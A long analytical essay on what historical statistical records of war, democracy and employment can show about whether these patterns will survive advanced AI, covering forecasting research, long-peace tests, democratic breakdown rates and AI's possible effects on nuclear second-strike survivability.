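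In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that modern wealth consists largely of credit and trade, so a conqueror who seized it would destroy its value and damage his own banks. He concluded that war would not pay, and he wrote the book because he feared that statesmen believed it would. People often misremember this as a prediction that there would be no war. The First World War impoverished the winners, which supported his argument. But leaders in 1914 were also acting from fear and alliance commitments, which an argument about profit does not address. Angell was also not entirely right about profit, since Germany took a large share of French output during the occupation of 1940–44.

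Bernard Brodie, an American strategist, edited *The Absolute Weapon* in 1946, within a year of Hiroshima. He wrote that the military's chief purpose had until then been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." Before any rival of the United States had an atomic bomb, he saw that a country's safety would depend on being able to strike back after a nuclear attack.

The absence of nuclear war since then is consistent with Brodie's forecast, though whether the weapons prevented one depends on the historical evidence on the long peace. His claim that armed forces would have almost no useful purpose other than averting war failed within four years, in Korea. The two superpowers also did not accept mutual vulnerability. According to History News Network's account of Brendan Green's history of the nuclear competition, both sides raced to build more accurate, stealthier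 and faster weapons, partly to escape a condition that many scholars thought inescapable.

All three men were right about an important mechanism but drew the wrong conclusion from it about what governments would do. Bloch knew what machine-age firepower would do to infantry, but he knew far less about how cabinets would act in a crisis. A forecaster who argues today that a technology has ended an old pattern also needs separate evidence about how governments will respond. These three famous cases can't show how often such arguments succeed.

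### Listing likenesses and differences

Neither the leaders who followed precedents nor the thinkers who discarded them had an agreed procedure for checking whether an old case still applied. May and the political scientist Richard Neustadt tried to supply one in *Thinking in Time* (1986), a book of advice for officials. Kritik Bakış's *Are America and China Condemned to Repeat History?* quotes May's earlier view that analogies should "point out criteria for a choice" instead of dictating the choice.

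In their method, an official first writes down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation. She then lists how each analogy that anyone has raised resembles the present case and how it differs. Finally, she traces how the situation arose, which often reveals that the problem is older than the one under discussion or different from it. They called this step the Goldberg rule, after a businessman who asked his managers "What's the story?" instead of "What's the problem?"

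The swine flu scare of 1976 is a good case for practicing comparison with a precedent. An influenza virus resembling the 1918 strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (Krause, 2006) describes how the memory of 1918 strongly influenced officials, who began a mass vaccination campaign against a pandemic that never came. The similarities to 1918 included the virus and its spread among young recruits. The differences included the lack of confirmed spread outside the camp and the availability of antibiotics, which doctors lacked in 1918. After listing both, officials might have made the vaccine but waited for a second outbreak before using it. They might also have vaccinated people right away, since the 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions and even a small chance of a repeat was worth preventing.

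The Vietnam debate shows that a list of differences is not enough. Ball had in effect used the method in October 1964, when he wrote a memorandum explaining why South Vietnam was not Korea. The United States had a United Nations mandate in Korea but not in Vietnam. South Korea had a stable government and people willing to fight, and the war there began with an open invasion by a large army. In June 1965 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, drew up his own list to show that the Americans in Vietnam were not the French of 1954. He argued that France had been a colonial power and was bitterly divided at home.

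Both lists of differences were accurate. The differences Ball listed between Korea and Vietnam mattered because they concerned the causes of success in Korea. France's colonial status turned out to matter less than the strength of the Vietnamese communists, which had not changed. Under Neustadt and May's method, an official must state what she thinks caused the earlier outcome so that colleagues can challenge it, but the method does not identify the cause for her. No controlled experiment seems to have tested whether officials who follow the whole method make better decisions than those who don't.

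### Testing analogies against outcomes

Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a related procedure in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. They asked experts to predict what the parties had decided in eight real conflicts. Some experts simply gave their judgement. Others listed as many analogies as they could, rated how similar each was to the target conflict, and matched each analogy's outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator then turned these answers into a forecast, which gave the experts less opportunity to bend the analogies towards a favoured conclusion.

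In forecasts of eight conflicts, unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Structured analogies were right 46% of the time, still less than half. Experts who could think of two or more analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time, but this may be partly because people who can recall several relevant cases probably know more about conflicts anyway. Eight conflicts is also a small sample.

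Konstantinos Nikolopoulos and colleagues tested structured analogies and group discussion in 2015. According to *Forecasting*, a large review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), these methods could make forecasts up to 50% more accurate than unaided judgement. Most of that gain came from discussion; structured analogies alone improved accuracy by only about 8%. Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration did not help, so the evidence is mixed on when experts should talk to each other. Petropoulos and colleagues add that it is often hard to say who counts as an expert.

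The procedure also depends on how the administrator describes the target. Green and Armstrong later applied it to global warming and asked experts for analogies to "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". The statistician Andrew Gelman found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed" in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013). Experts asked for past alarms will think of different cases from experts asked for past pollution problems, so the wording settles much of the answer before anyone rates a similarity. This is the reference class problem again, and scoring the analogies carefully does not remove it.

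### Tetlock's forecasters

Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts for tens of thousands of forecasts on political and economic questions, such as whether a government would fall or an economy would grow. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On the whole, the experts did barely better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules that extended recent trends.

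Experts' accuracy depended more on how they reasoned than on their politics or credentials. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's terms, calling experts who explained everything through one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who combined many smaller ideas "foxes". Foxes forecast better, and hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range questions in their own speciality. But when Tetlock asked foxes to imagine detailed scenarios, they found so many plausible that their probabilities added up to more than 100%. Anyone who imagines how AI might overturn a long-standing pattern could make the same error.

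Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers then entered a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) recounts that they recruited about 5,000 volunteers and found that the top 2% were consistently accurate. The questions had clear answers, such as whether six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 1 January 2014. One volunteer put the chance at 2%. The organisers scored each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores were better. The talks did not resume, so that forecast scored 0.0004, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

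In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model score 55,463 of these volunteers' written explanations for sixty patterns of reasoning, then compared the scores with accuracy. Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the explanations. Only 19% used past occurrences or data statistically, for example by working out a base rate.

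Forecasters who looked only at the details of the current question and ignored precedent did worse over a season. This pattern had the third-largest negative weight of the sixty in the model that predicted a forecaster's accuracy. Drawing an analogy to another event had no weight in the model for single forecasts. Causal reasoning had a slightly negative weight in both models, though on its own it was not associated with lower accuracy. These are correlations, and careful people may look up precedents but forecast well for other reasons.

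An experiment within the tournament gives firmer evidence. The organisers gave a randomly chosen group a course in probability that included advice to look for comparable past cases. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the course took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6 to 11% over four years. Karvetski and colleagues found that such training also made forecasters more likely to reason statistically and to weigh precedents against what was different about the current case. The course covered several skills, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the use of precedent.

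Most of these questions stayed open for weeks or months. Questions about great-power war or the future of work run for decades, and there is little evidence on how accurately people forecast that far ahead. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues published a study of forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. One possible reason is that a weapons programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants that a specialist can watch, while a border can move because a government suddenly collapses.

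## What long statistical records of war, work and democracy can prove

Tetlock's forecasters usually learned within months whether they had been right. A planner who wants to know whether the great powers will still be at peace in 2046 can't get feedback that quickly, so she has to rely on the long record. Statisticians judge such a record by asking how often luck would produce an equally good run if the underlying risk had never changed. If luck would often produce it, the run is weak evidence of a change. Statisticians have argued about this kind of evidence most in the case of war.

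### Wars as random arrivals

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English meteorologist and pacifist who drove ambulances in the First World War, collected figures on what he called deadly quarrels, from murders to world wars. In the first part of his two-part model, wars between states begin at random, with the same chance every year, which statisticians call a Poisson process. Under this model, a long peace makes the next war neither more nor less likely.

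The sizes of wars follow a power law, in which the probability that a war kills x people is

Pr(x) ∝ x^−α

α determines how quickly wars become rarer as they get larger. Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, checked the model with modern methods and estimated α at about 1.53 for wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. At that value, wars of at least ten times a given size are only about 3.4 times as rare as wars of at least that size.

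Clauset, a computer scientist, illustrates how strange power laws are by imagining that Americans' heights followed one, with the same average as now. About 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking down a line of these people would pass long runs of tiny ones and might decide that Americans were shrinking, until a giant appeared. Wars could follow the same pattern, in which case a few quiet decades would often look like a trend towards peace even if the process that produces wars never changed.

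### Clauset's test of the long peace

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Clauset tested whether the years since the Second World War have been more peaceful than chance would explain. He took the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 and measured their size by battle deaths, as recorded by the Correlates of War project, a standard source for conflict researchers. He kept the year each war began but replaced its size with one drawn at random from the whole list. Repeating this many times produced alternative histories in which the distribution of war sizes never changes.

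A war counts as large here if at least 26,625 people died in battle, which puts it in the top quarter of wars by deaths. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. The rate fell by about half, but the drop could be chance, since 62% of the simulated histories contain a stretch at least as long and as peaceful. About 11% contain a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939, when ten large wars began.

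The 62% figure is high because it includes quiet stretches anywhere in the 181 years. Someone who thinks the Second World War changed the world has one particular stretch in mind. If the 24 large wars had arrived at a steady average rate, a given 64-year period would contain about 8.5 of them, and the chance of five or fewer would be around 15%. That makes luck a less plausible explanation, but 15% is still above the 5% threshold that researchers conventionally use.

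Clauset then estimated that the post-war pace would have to continue for another 100 to 140 years to pass that test. Even if no large war had begun after 2003, the pace would have passed the test only a few decades sooner. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has ruled out that earlier date, because it has killed far more than 26,625 soldiers and so counts as a large war.

A test with so few large wars can easily miss a real change, so Clauset's result doesn't prove that nothing changed. He concludes only that any change can't have been dramatic. Alliances, trade and the spread of democracy may be lowering the risk of war too slowly to show up in the data yet. In the Nautilus interview *Here's Why Our Postwar "Long Peace" Is Fragile*, he suggested that a model with information about who fought, where and why could make such a change detectable somewhat sooner.

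Clauset was also testing a slightly different pattern from the planner's, because he counted wars between any two states and hers concerns only the great powers. His five large post-war cases include Vietnam and the war between Iran and Iraq. He suggests that peace among the European powers may have coincided with more war in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia, which would keep the world total steady. A planner who cares only about the great powers could accept all his numbers and still think that something changed among them, but she would have even fewer wars to test that with.

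Clauset doesn't think his model holds for all of human history. Under it, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years, so he argues that such a war would probably have happened already if the same rules had always applied. He concludes that the rules must have changed at some point before 1823. He can't say why they seem to have stayed the same since then, while population, technology and the number of states changed enormously.

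### Studies that do find a change

In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, the Oslo statisticians Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) worked from almost the same list of wars. They modelled the sizes of all the wars, not only the largest, and looked for a change-point, a year after which the data follow a different distribution. Their best estimate was 1950, and they concluded that the series was less steady than earlier work had found. The University of Oslo magazine Apollon reported that wars after Korea had killed about a quarter as many people as those before.

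The date when the long peace began is uncertain. Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, found that 1939 and 1965 were also likely. An earlier version of the analysis had favoured 1965, according to *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Céline Cunen pointed out there that Clauset had tested only 1945. Moving the start from 1945 to 1950 matters because it puts the Korean War, one of the deadliest wars since 1945, in the more violent period before it.

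The two results are compatible because a method that uses all the wars mostly reflects the small and medium ones. The typical war may have become smaller while the chance of an enormous one stayed much the same. A planner worried about a third world war cares about the largest wars, and every method has only a handful of those to draw on.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, searched for changes without assuming how many there had been. They tested their method on artificial data, then applied it to two lists of wars. They found changes at around 1910 and 1950, and possible ones in the 1830s and in 1994. On this evidence, the first half of the twentieth century was the abnormal period. The peace since then might be partly a return to something more like the nineteenth century, when great powers fought one another, but not on the scale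 of the world wars.

#### Dividing by population

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose to measure war before they run any tests. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whose book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) made the decline of violence a public controversy, measures war deaths as a share of population. According to National Geographic, he does so because it allows comparison over thousands of years and accounts for the size of states.

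Measuring war deaths as raw totals or as a share of world population can lead to opposite conclusions about whether wars have become less severe. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, examined 570 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil wars. With raw deaths, the average probability that wars had become less severe never rose above 37%, whichever year he took as the turning point. When he divided deaths by world population, it passed 66% for turning points from 1940 onwards and was highest for 1947.

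Clauset objects that dividing battle deaths by world population assumes that violence grows in proportion to population, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. World population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always produces a decline. Pinker's measure is still the right one for estimating a random person's risk of dying in battle, but it is less useful to a planner who wants to know whether governments have become less willing to fight.

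Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, tried to measure how willing states are to start conflicts by allowing for how many opportunities they had to fight one another. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his book *Only the Dead*, in which the median rate of starting conflicts, leaving aside the jumps during the world wars, quadruples from 1815 to the end of the Cold War and then falls by more than half. According to the university's Mershon Center for security studies, he called that fall "about the only good news". He found no sign that wars, once begun, had become less deadly. If he is right, planners should expect fewer crises than during the Cold War, but no better odds that a war will stay small.

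A reviewer for PRIO thought Braumoeller was attacking a claim that Pinker had not made. Pinker describes a jagged, reversible decline in violence, mostly since 1945, that depends on trade and strong states, rather than steady progress towards peace. That weaker claim is easier to defend but less useful for forecasting, because the decline would last only as long as those conditions.

### What 81 quiet years are worth

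The average time between large wars gives a planner a starting rate for judging how much the quiet since 1945 should change her mind. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) lists 565 conflicts from the year 1 to 2015 and measures the gaps between the largest ones. For conflicts that killed at least ten million people, the average gap is 133 years in a table in that paper and 136 years in Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). Scaling past deaths to today's world population shortens the average gap to 52 years.

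If such wars arrive at random with an average wait of T years, the chance of seeing none in t years is

P(none in t years) = e^(−t/T)

If the average wait T is 136 years, the chance of 81 quiet years is e^(−81/136), or 55%, so a peace this long was more likely than not even if the risk did not change in 1945. If the risk had fallen tenfold, the average wait would be 1,360 years and the chance of 81 quiet years would be 94%. A peace this long is therefore 94/55, or about 1.7, times as likely if the risk fell tenfold as if it stayed the same.

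According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, Braumoeller found an average of two systemic wars (wars that draw in most of the major powers) per century over five centuries. This gives another starting rate, about a 2% chance a year.

| Average wait without a change | Chance of 81 quiet years, no change | Chance if the risk fell tenfold | How strongly the quiet favours the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
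| 136 years (Cirillo and Taleb, raw) | 55% | 94% | 1.7 times |
| 52 years (Cirillo and Taleb, scaled to population) | 21% | 86% | 4.1 times |
| 50 years (Braumoeller) | 20% | 85% | 4.3 times |

A planner who thought a tenfold fall and no change equally likely in 1945 should now give the fall 63% on the first row and about 80% on the other two. If she had given it only 10%, she should now give it 16% or about 31%. These are real updates, but none is close to proof. On the raw rate, even the belief that such wars had become impossible would gain a factor of only 1.8, since no belief can make the peace more than 100% likely. The peace would have to last about 450 years on the raw rate, or about 170 on the scaled one, to favour a tenfold fall by twenty to one. Braumoeller's figure of 150 years is how long it takes for the probability of unbroken peace to drop below 5% if the chance of war is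 2% a year.

The absence of a catastrophic war since the invention of nuclear weapons is equally weak evidence that they didn't make one more likely. If they had doubled the risk, cutting the average wait from 136 years to 68, there would still have been a 30% chance of reaching 2026 without such a war.

The raw figure of 136 years is probably too high for modern conditions, because it averages over centuries when the world had so few people that a war could hardly kill ten million, and because historians have lost track of many early wars. But Cirillo and Taleb also count mass killings under Stalin and Mao, which makes the wait shorter than it would be for wars alone. The planner can't fix this by averaging 52 and 136 years, because the two figures differ in what they count as the same risk.

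In a passage for the review by Petropoulos and colleagues, Cirillo says that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically". That goes slightly too far, since a factor of four is still some evidence. The passage recalls the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle. He thought in the 1850s that war was dying out because his country had until recently enjoyed nearly forty years of peace, but France and Prussia were at war by 1870.

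### Democracy over five thousand years and over seventy

The same pattern can look likely to break or almost certain to last depending on the reference class, and democracy is the clearest case. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, starts from the record of all states. The first states appeared about five thousand years ago, and nearly all states since have been dictatorships. Democracy has been common for about two hundred years, and during that time the number of democracies fell from 29 to 12 between 1922 and 1942, by the political scientist Samuel Huntington's count.

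Garfinkel pointed out that trends lasting a couple of centuries often reverse. Democracy in ancient Greece mostly died out after a few hundred years. Witch-hunting surged in Europe in the early sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. He concluded that, under conditions he specified, there was about a four-in-five chance that a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies a thousand years from now. He also made a causal argument about automation, but found the trend discouraging even without it.

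A rule of thumb for durations gives nearly the same answer. In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed that, if we observe something at a random moment in its life and it has lasted T years so far, the chance that it lasts at least t more is T/(T + t). Democracy has lasted two centuries, so its chance of lasting another thousand years is 200/1,200, or 17%, and the chance that it ends before then is 83%. Its chance of lasting another twenty years is 200/220, or 91%. A long record of dictatorship is therefore compatible with confidence that democracy will last through the period most AI planners care about, although the rule uses no information about democracy except its age.

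Critics of Garfinkel's argument can pick a different reference class, such as social changes that survived their first two centuries. Christianity and Islam spread and have not retreated for well over a thousand years, and states have lasted for five thousand. Nobody has counted what share of the changes in this class later reversed. Garfinkel agreed that a database of such trends would be useful. Until someone builds one, "often reverse" could mean most of them or one in twenty.

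#### The income threshold

Rich democracies are the most reassuring class. In a 1997 article, Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied 135 countries from 1950 to 1990. No democracy in their data collapsed at an income per person above $6,055, the level in Argentina just before its 1976 coup. That is in 1985 dollars, or roughly $18,000 today. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level, while 39 of 69 poorer ones collapsed. In 1996 they and two colleagues had estimated how long a democracy could be expected to last at each income level, which is easy to convert to a yearly risk.

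| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Expected life of a democracy | Yearly chance of breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | 8.5 years | 12% |
| $1,000–2,000 | 16 years | 6% |
| $2,000–4,000 | 33 years | 3% |
| $4,000–6,000 | 100 years | 1% |
| Above $6,055 | no breakdowns in 736 country-years | see below |

The exact income above which no democracy has failed is partly an artefact, because any list of failed democracies has a richest member. The steep fall in risk as income rises is much better evidence that income, or something closely tied to it, affects whether democracies survive.

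The absence of failures in 736 country-years from 1950 to 1990 also did not show that the risk above the line was zero. If the true risk had been 0.4% a year, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing no failures. At that rate, a given rich democracy has about an 8% chance of failing within twenty years, which a planner would take seriously. This calculation also treats every country-year as a separate test, which is wrong because most of the rich democracies were allies of the United States, which had its own reasons to keep them stable.

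Exceptions have since appeared. The Thai army overthrew an elected government in 2006, when the country's income was close to the threshold. Varieties of Democracy, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, later classified Turkey and Hungary as electoral autocracies, countries that hold elections on unfair terms. Both had incomes well above the threshold. Przeworski defines democracy mainly by whether the government can lose an election, and both cases are arguable by that test. If all three count as failures and about forty democracies a year have been above the threshold since 1990, there have been three failures in about 1,400 country-years, or 0.2% a year. That rate is within the range consistent with the earlier record of no failures.

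Breakdowns elsewhere are more common. Between 2020 and 2023, coups or seizures of power by presidents ended elected governments in Mali, Myanmar, Tunisia, Burkina Faso and Niger, none of which was rich. With around ninety democracies in the world, that is a little over 1% a year. Counting gradual erosion would raise the rate, but researchers disagree about when erosion becomes a breakdown, whereas coups are easy to date.

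### Work: many figures from one industrialisation

Employment has by far the densest record of the three patterns. The United States has published an unemployment rate nearly every month since January 1948, for a total of more than 900 readings. Economists have extended the American series back to 1890 and the British one to the middle of the nineteenth century. Farming employed about 41% of American workers in 1900 and fewer than 2% in 2000, while total employment rose about fivefold. Unemployment reached about 25% in 1933 and later fell, and the series as a whole has no upward trend that anyone could link to machines.

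The early part of the unemployment series is less reliable than it looks. British figures from before the First World War come largely from trade unions that paid benefits to members out of work, so they leave out most unskilled workers. For the United States, the economist Stanley Lebergott had to infer unemployment between census years by assuming that employment moved closely with output. In 1986 Christina Romer applied his methods to data from after the Second World War and got a series about as volatile as the pre-war one. Much of the drop in volatility that economists had seen after the war therefore came from how Lebergott had built the earlier numbers. Counts of ancient wars could also mislead because of how they were compiled.

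The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In the mid-1950s about 97% of American men aged 25 to 54 had a job or were looking for one, and now about 89% do or are. Working hours have also fallen, from close to 3,000 a year for a full-time worker in an industrial country in 1870 to about 1,800 for an American today. The economy has therefore absorbed displaced workers partly through shorter hours, so the number of jobs has held up but the hours each worker puts in have not.

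Nine hundred readings are not nine hundred tests, because this month's unemployment is usually close to last month's. When each reading has a correlation of ρ with the one before, a series of n readings is worth about

n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones for the purpose of estimating an average. With ρ at 0.97, a plausible value for monthly unemployment, 940 readings are worth about fourteen. More frequent surveys would add hardly anything. An economist would learn more from another century than from daily data.

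Fourteen readings are enough to estimate normal unemployment in the post-war American economy to within about a percentage point. The planner, however, wants to know whether people still find work after machines take over most of what they do. For that question, the record contains essentially one industrialisation, which began in Britain and spread. Dozens of countries have moved most of their farmers into other jobs, and each is a useful case for studying the mechanisation of farming. But the later countries imported machines designed in the earlier ones and sold goods into the same world market, so their successes were linked. No country has yet run out of work that people do better or more cheaply than machines, so data from more countries or months would not answer her question.

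### How many independent cases each pattern has

| Pattern | Size of the record | Why it contains fewer separate cases |
|---|---|---|
| Long peace | 95 interstate wars, 1823–2003; about two systemic wars a century | One quiet stretch of 81 years, much of it with the same two leading powers |
| Survival of rich democracies | 32 democracies and 736 country-years without a failure, 1950–90 | Mostly allies of one superpower during one rivalry |
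| Labour absorption | More than 900 monthly readings in the United States alone | About fourteen independent readings, all from one industrialisation |

The record of war contains many separate events but very few of the size that matters. The record of democracy covers many countries, though the rich ones were protected by the same power. The employment record is long and detailed but comes from a single process. Ranking confidence in the three patterns by the amount of data would put the economy's absorption of workers first, which is right if conditions stay within the observed range. If AI takes the economy outside that range, the employment record loses its advantage and democracy becomes the better-documented pattern, because countries have at least differed in income and some have lost their democracies.

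The three patterns are also not independent. Since 1945, largely the same countries have stayed rich, democratic and close to full employment, and they have also been at peace with one another. If a planner gives each pattern a 90% chance of lasting another twenty years and assumes they are independent, she gets a 73% chance that all three last and a 0.1% chance that all three fail. If all three depend on a single shared cause, the chance that all three last is 90% and the chance that all three fail is 10%. She can't tell from the statistics which assumption is closer to the truth, because the patterns have never failed together among these countries in the period the data cover, so she would do well to prepare for a 10% chance that all three fail.

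## Historical evidence on why the great powers have not fought since 1945

Eighty-one years without a great-power war is too short a period to prove that the risk has fallen, so planners need to consider what might have lowered it. In a 2017 talk, Dafoe said that some of his colleagues thought democracy, capitalism and nuclear weapons had made such wars obsolete. He cautioned against rounding a small probability down to zero. Other scholars attribute the absence of great-power war to the falling gains from conquest, a norm against taking territory, or American power.

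One way to separate these causes is to ask whether each applied to the countries most likely to fight. Until 1991 those were the United States and the Soviet Union, and today they are the United States and China.

### Nuclear deterrence

In the 1986 article that named the long peace, Gaddis gave several reasons for it, including the simplicity of a world with two dominant powers, the satellites that let each side watch the other's missiles, and nuclear weapons. According to E-International Relations, he thought nuclear weapons made it hard for American and Soviet leaders to feel the optimism that has usually come before wars.

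Jervis, in *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), explained how nuclear weapons differ from other weapons. A nuclear war would destroy far more than the Second World War did, neither side would escape, and it could be over in hours. Speed matters because leaders in a slower war can make concessions once the costs become unbearable. It also makes leaders cautious in a crisis, when a small accident could get out of hand. Kennedy remarked, "There is always some so-and-so who doesn't get the word," when he learned during the Cuban missile crisis that an American spy plane had strayed over the Soviet Union.

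Jervis was answering Mueller's *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons*, which argued that the peace would have held without them. Both superpowers came out of the Second World War with most of what they wanted, and both vividly remembered how destructive it had been. Stalin also knew how much the United States could produce, because it had sent him 409,526 trucks and enough food to give every Soviet soldier half a pound a day. If the Soviet army had overrun Western Europe, it would have faced a long war against an American economy it could not reach. Mueller compared nuclear war to a jump from the 50th floor and a repeat of the Second World War to a jump from the fifth. He argued that the higher jump is more frightening, but that hardly anyone who enjoys life would try either.

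Jervis replied that most Germans and Japanese survived their defeat and many later prospered, while the Allies were better off than if they had given in. Conventional war also lets leaders hope for a quick victory, like Germany's in 1940 or Israel's in 1967.

The causes Mueller proposed instead of nuclear weapons have weakened. The youngest soldiers of 1945 are now in their late nineties, and China is not content with the status of Taiwan. The peace has continued anyway, which slightly favours Jervis. Mueller did allow that nuclear weapons might help prevent a war if a great power feared it was about to lose an arms race catastrophically, though he judged that this had never been likely. A race for advanced AI could create that fear.

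Pinker, too, gives nuclear weapons little credit for the peace. Engelsberg Ideas' *Can nuclear deterrence preserve the Long Peace between major powers?* observes that people who explain the peace by norms tend to be wary of arguments for keeping arsenals on alert. Strategists who work on those arsenals have the opposite bias.

Even if Jervis is right, deterrence does not stop all fighting. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969, when both countries had nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought in 2025, and India struck infrastructure connected with Pakistan's nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

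### What a second strike requires

Nuclear weapons deter a rival's attack only if enough of them might survive it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani said an attacker could prevent retaliation by destroying a country's whole arsenal at once, cutting the links between its leaders and their forces, or shooting down the missiles fired in reply. To protect their arsenals, the United States uses silos, submarines and bombers, Britain uses only submarines, and Russia and China also move missiles around on trucks.

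Silos have become much easier to destroy. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (International Security, 2017) that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, about 166 silos would survive at the 1985 odds and about two at the 2017 odds. Better navigation and guidance caused this change, without modern AI. The country under attack could still launch its missiles before the warheads arrived, but it would have only minutes to decide.

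At times, a second strike was doubtful. Around 1950 some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it could build up its arsenal. Mueller recounts that General Omar Bradley thought this "folly", because the Soviets could still have invaded Western Europe and started another long war. Later in the Cold War, the US Navy at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, according to Lieber and Press. The United States did not attack then either, but the Soviet Union also had missiles on land.

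*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes the view of some strategists that even a vulnerable arsenal deters. An attacker who expects to destroy 95% of a large arsenal still has to consider retaliation with the other 5%. The two Cold War episodes support this view, though they are only two cases, and the United States could not count on escaping serious harm in either.

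### Finding submarines

Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment who joined Lalwani in the interview, said AI might find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that detect steel hulls, and satellite radar that looks for wakes. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines. China is investing in such drones and in a programme called Transparent Oceans. The political scientist Michael Horowitz discussed both in testimony to a US congressional commission, but called his conclusions tentative because so little information is public (Horowitz 2026). *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) warned that navies may be unable to keep missile submarines hidden by the 2050s.

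More recent analyses give less cause for alarm. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that, of these, only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, can improve detection, and only in small steps. He thought a threat to missile submarines was highly unlikely in the coming decades.

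*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) explained that better software can only do so much to detect submarines, because any program sensitive enough to catch a faint one will also raise more false alarms. Submarines are also getting quieter while the sea gets noisier. Nuclear submarines are already so hard to hear that they occasionally collide with one another.

The same technology also helps to protect submarines. Russia and China keep theirs in defended waters near home, where they can install sensors and mines more easily than a distant enemy can. To hunt them, American attack submarines would have to enter those waters. The US Navy had 50 attack submarines in 2022, down from 96 in 1985. Stefanick expected missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

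An attacker also has to find nearly all of a country's submarines at once, because a single one can carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy. Suppose a country has ten at sea and AI gives its rival a 90% chance of locating each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of locating all ten is 35%. To raise that to 95%, the rival would need a 99.5% chance of locating each submarine, and it could not rehearse the attack.

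The planner who worried about AI exposing the submarines can therefore worry less about the 2030s, but she should be less confident about the 2050s, when submarines that enter service in the next decade will still be on patrol. The reassuring forecasts also assume that technology advances slowly enough for navies to respond.

### Finding trucks and cutting costs

AI is more useful against missiles on trucks, because the task is to recognise known objects in huge numbers of images. China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. Satellites have also become far cheaper. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares the French SPOT satellites of 1986 to 1993, which cost $200 million each and showed details 10 metres across, with today's SkySats, which cost under $5 million and show details half a metre across.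 Planet, which runs the SkySats, can photograph a target about six times a day and plans to reach 30.

At 30 passes a day, the average gap between passes is 48 minutes. In that time, a truck carrying a launcher at 60 kilometres an hour could travel up to 48 kilometres, leaving an area of about 7,200 square kilometres to search. With a two-minute gap, the area would be about 13 square kilometres. The search area grows with the square of the gap, so AI would help most by keeping a launcher in view almost continuously.

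Missile crews can make mobile missiles difficult to track from space. *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* (MacDonald 2023) argued that other scholars had assumed the crews would operate badly, and that simple changes in their procedures would keep the missiles safe today. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's doctoral thesis, found that cheap countermeasures could also defeat radar satellites. Lalwani mentioned netting over roads, decoy trucks and, in a crisis, attacks on the satellites. Fetter and Sankaran add that large constellations of small satellites could make a country's own warning and communication systems harder to destroy.

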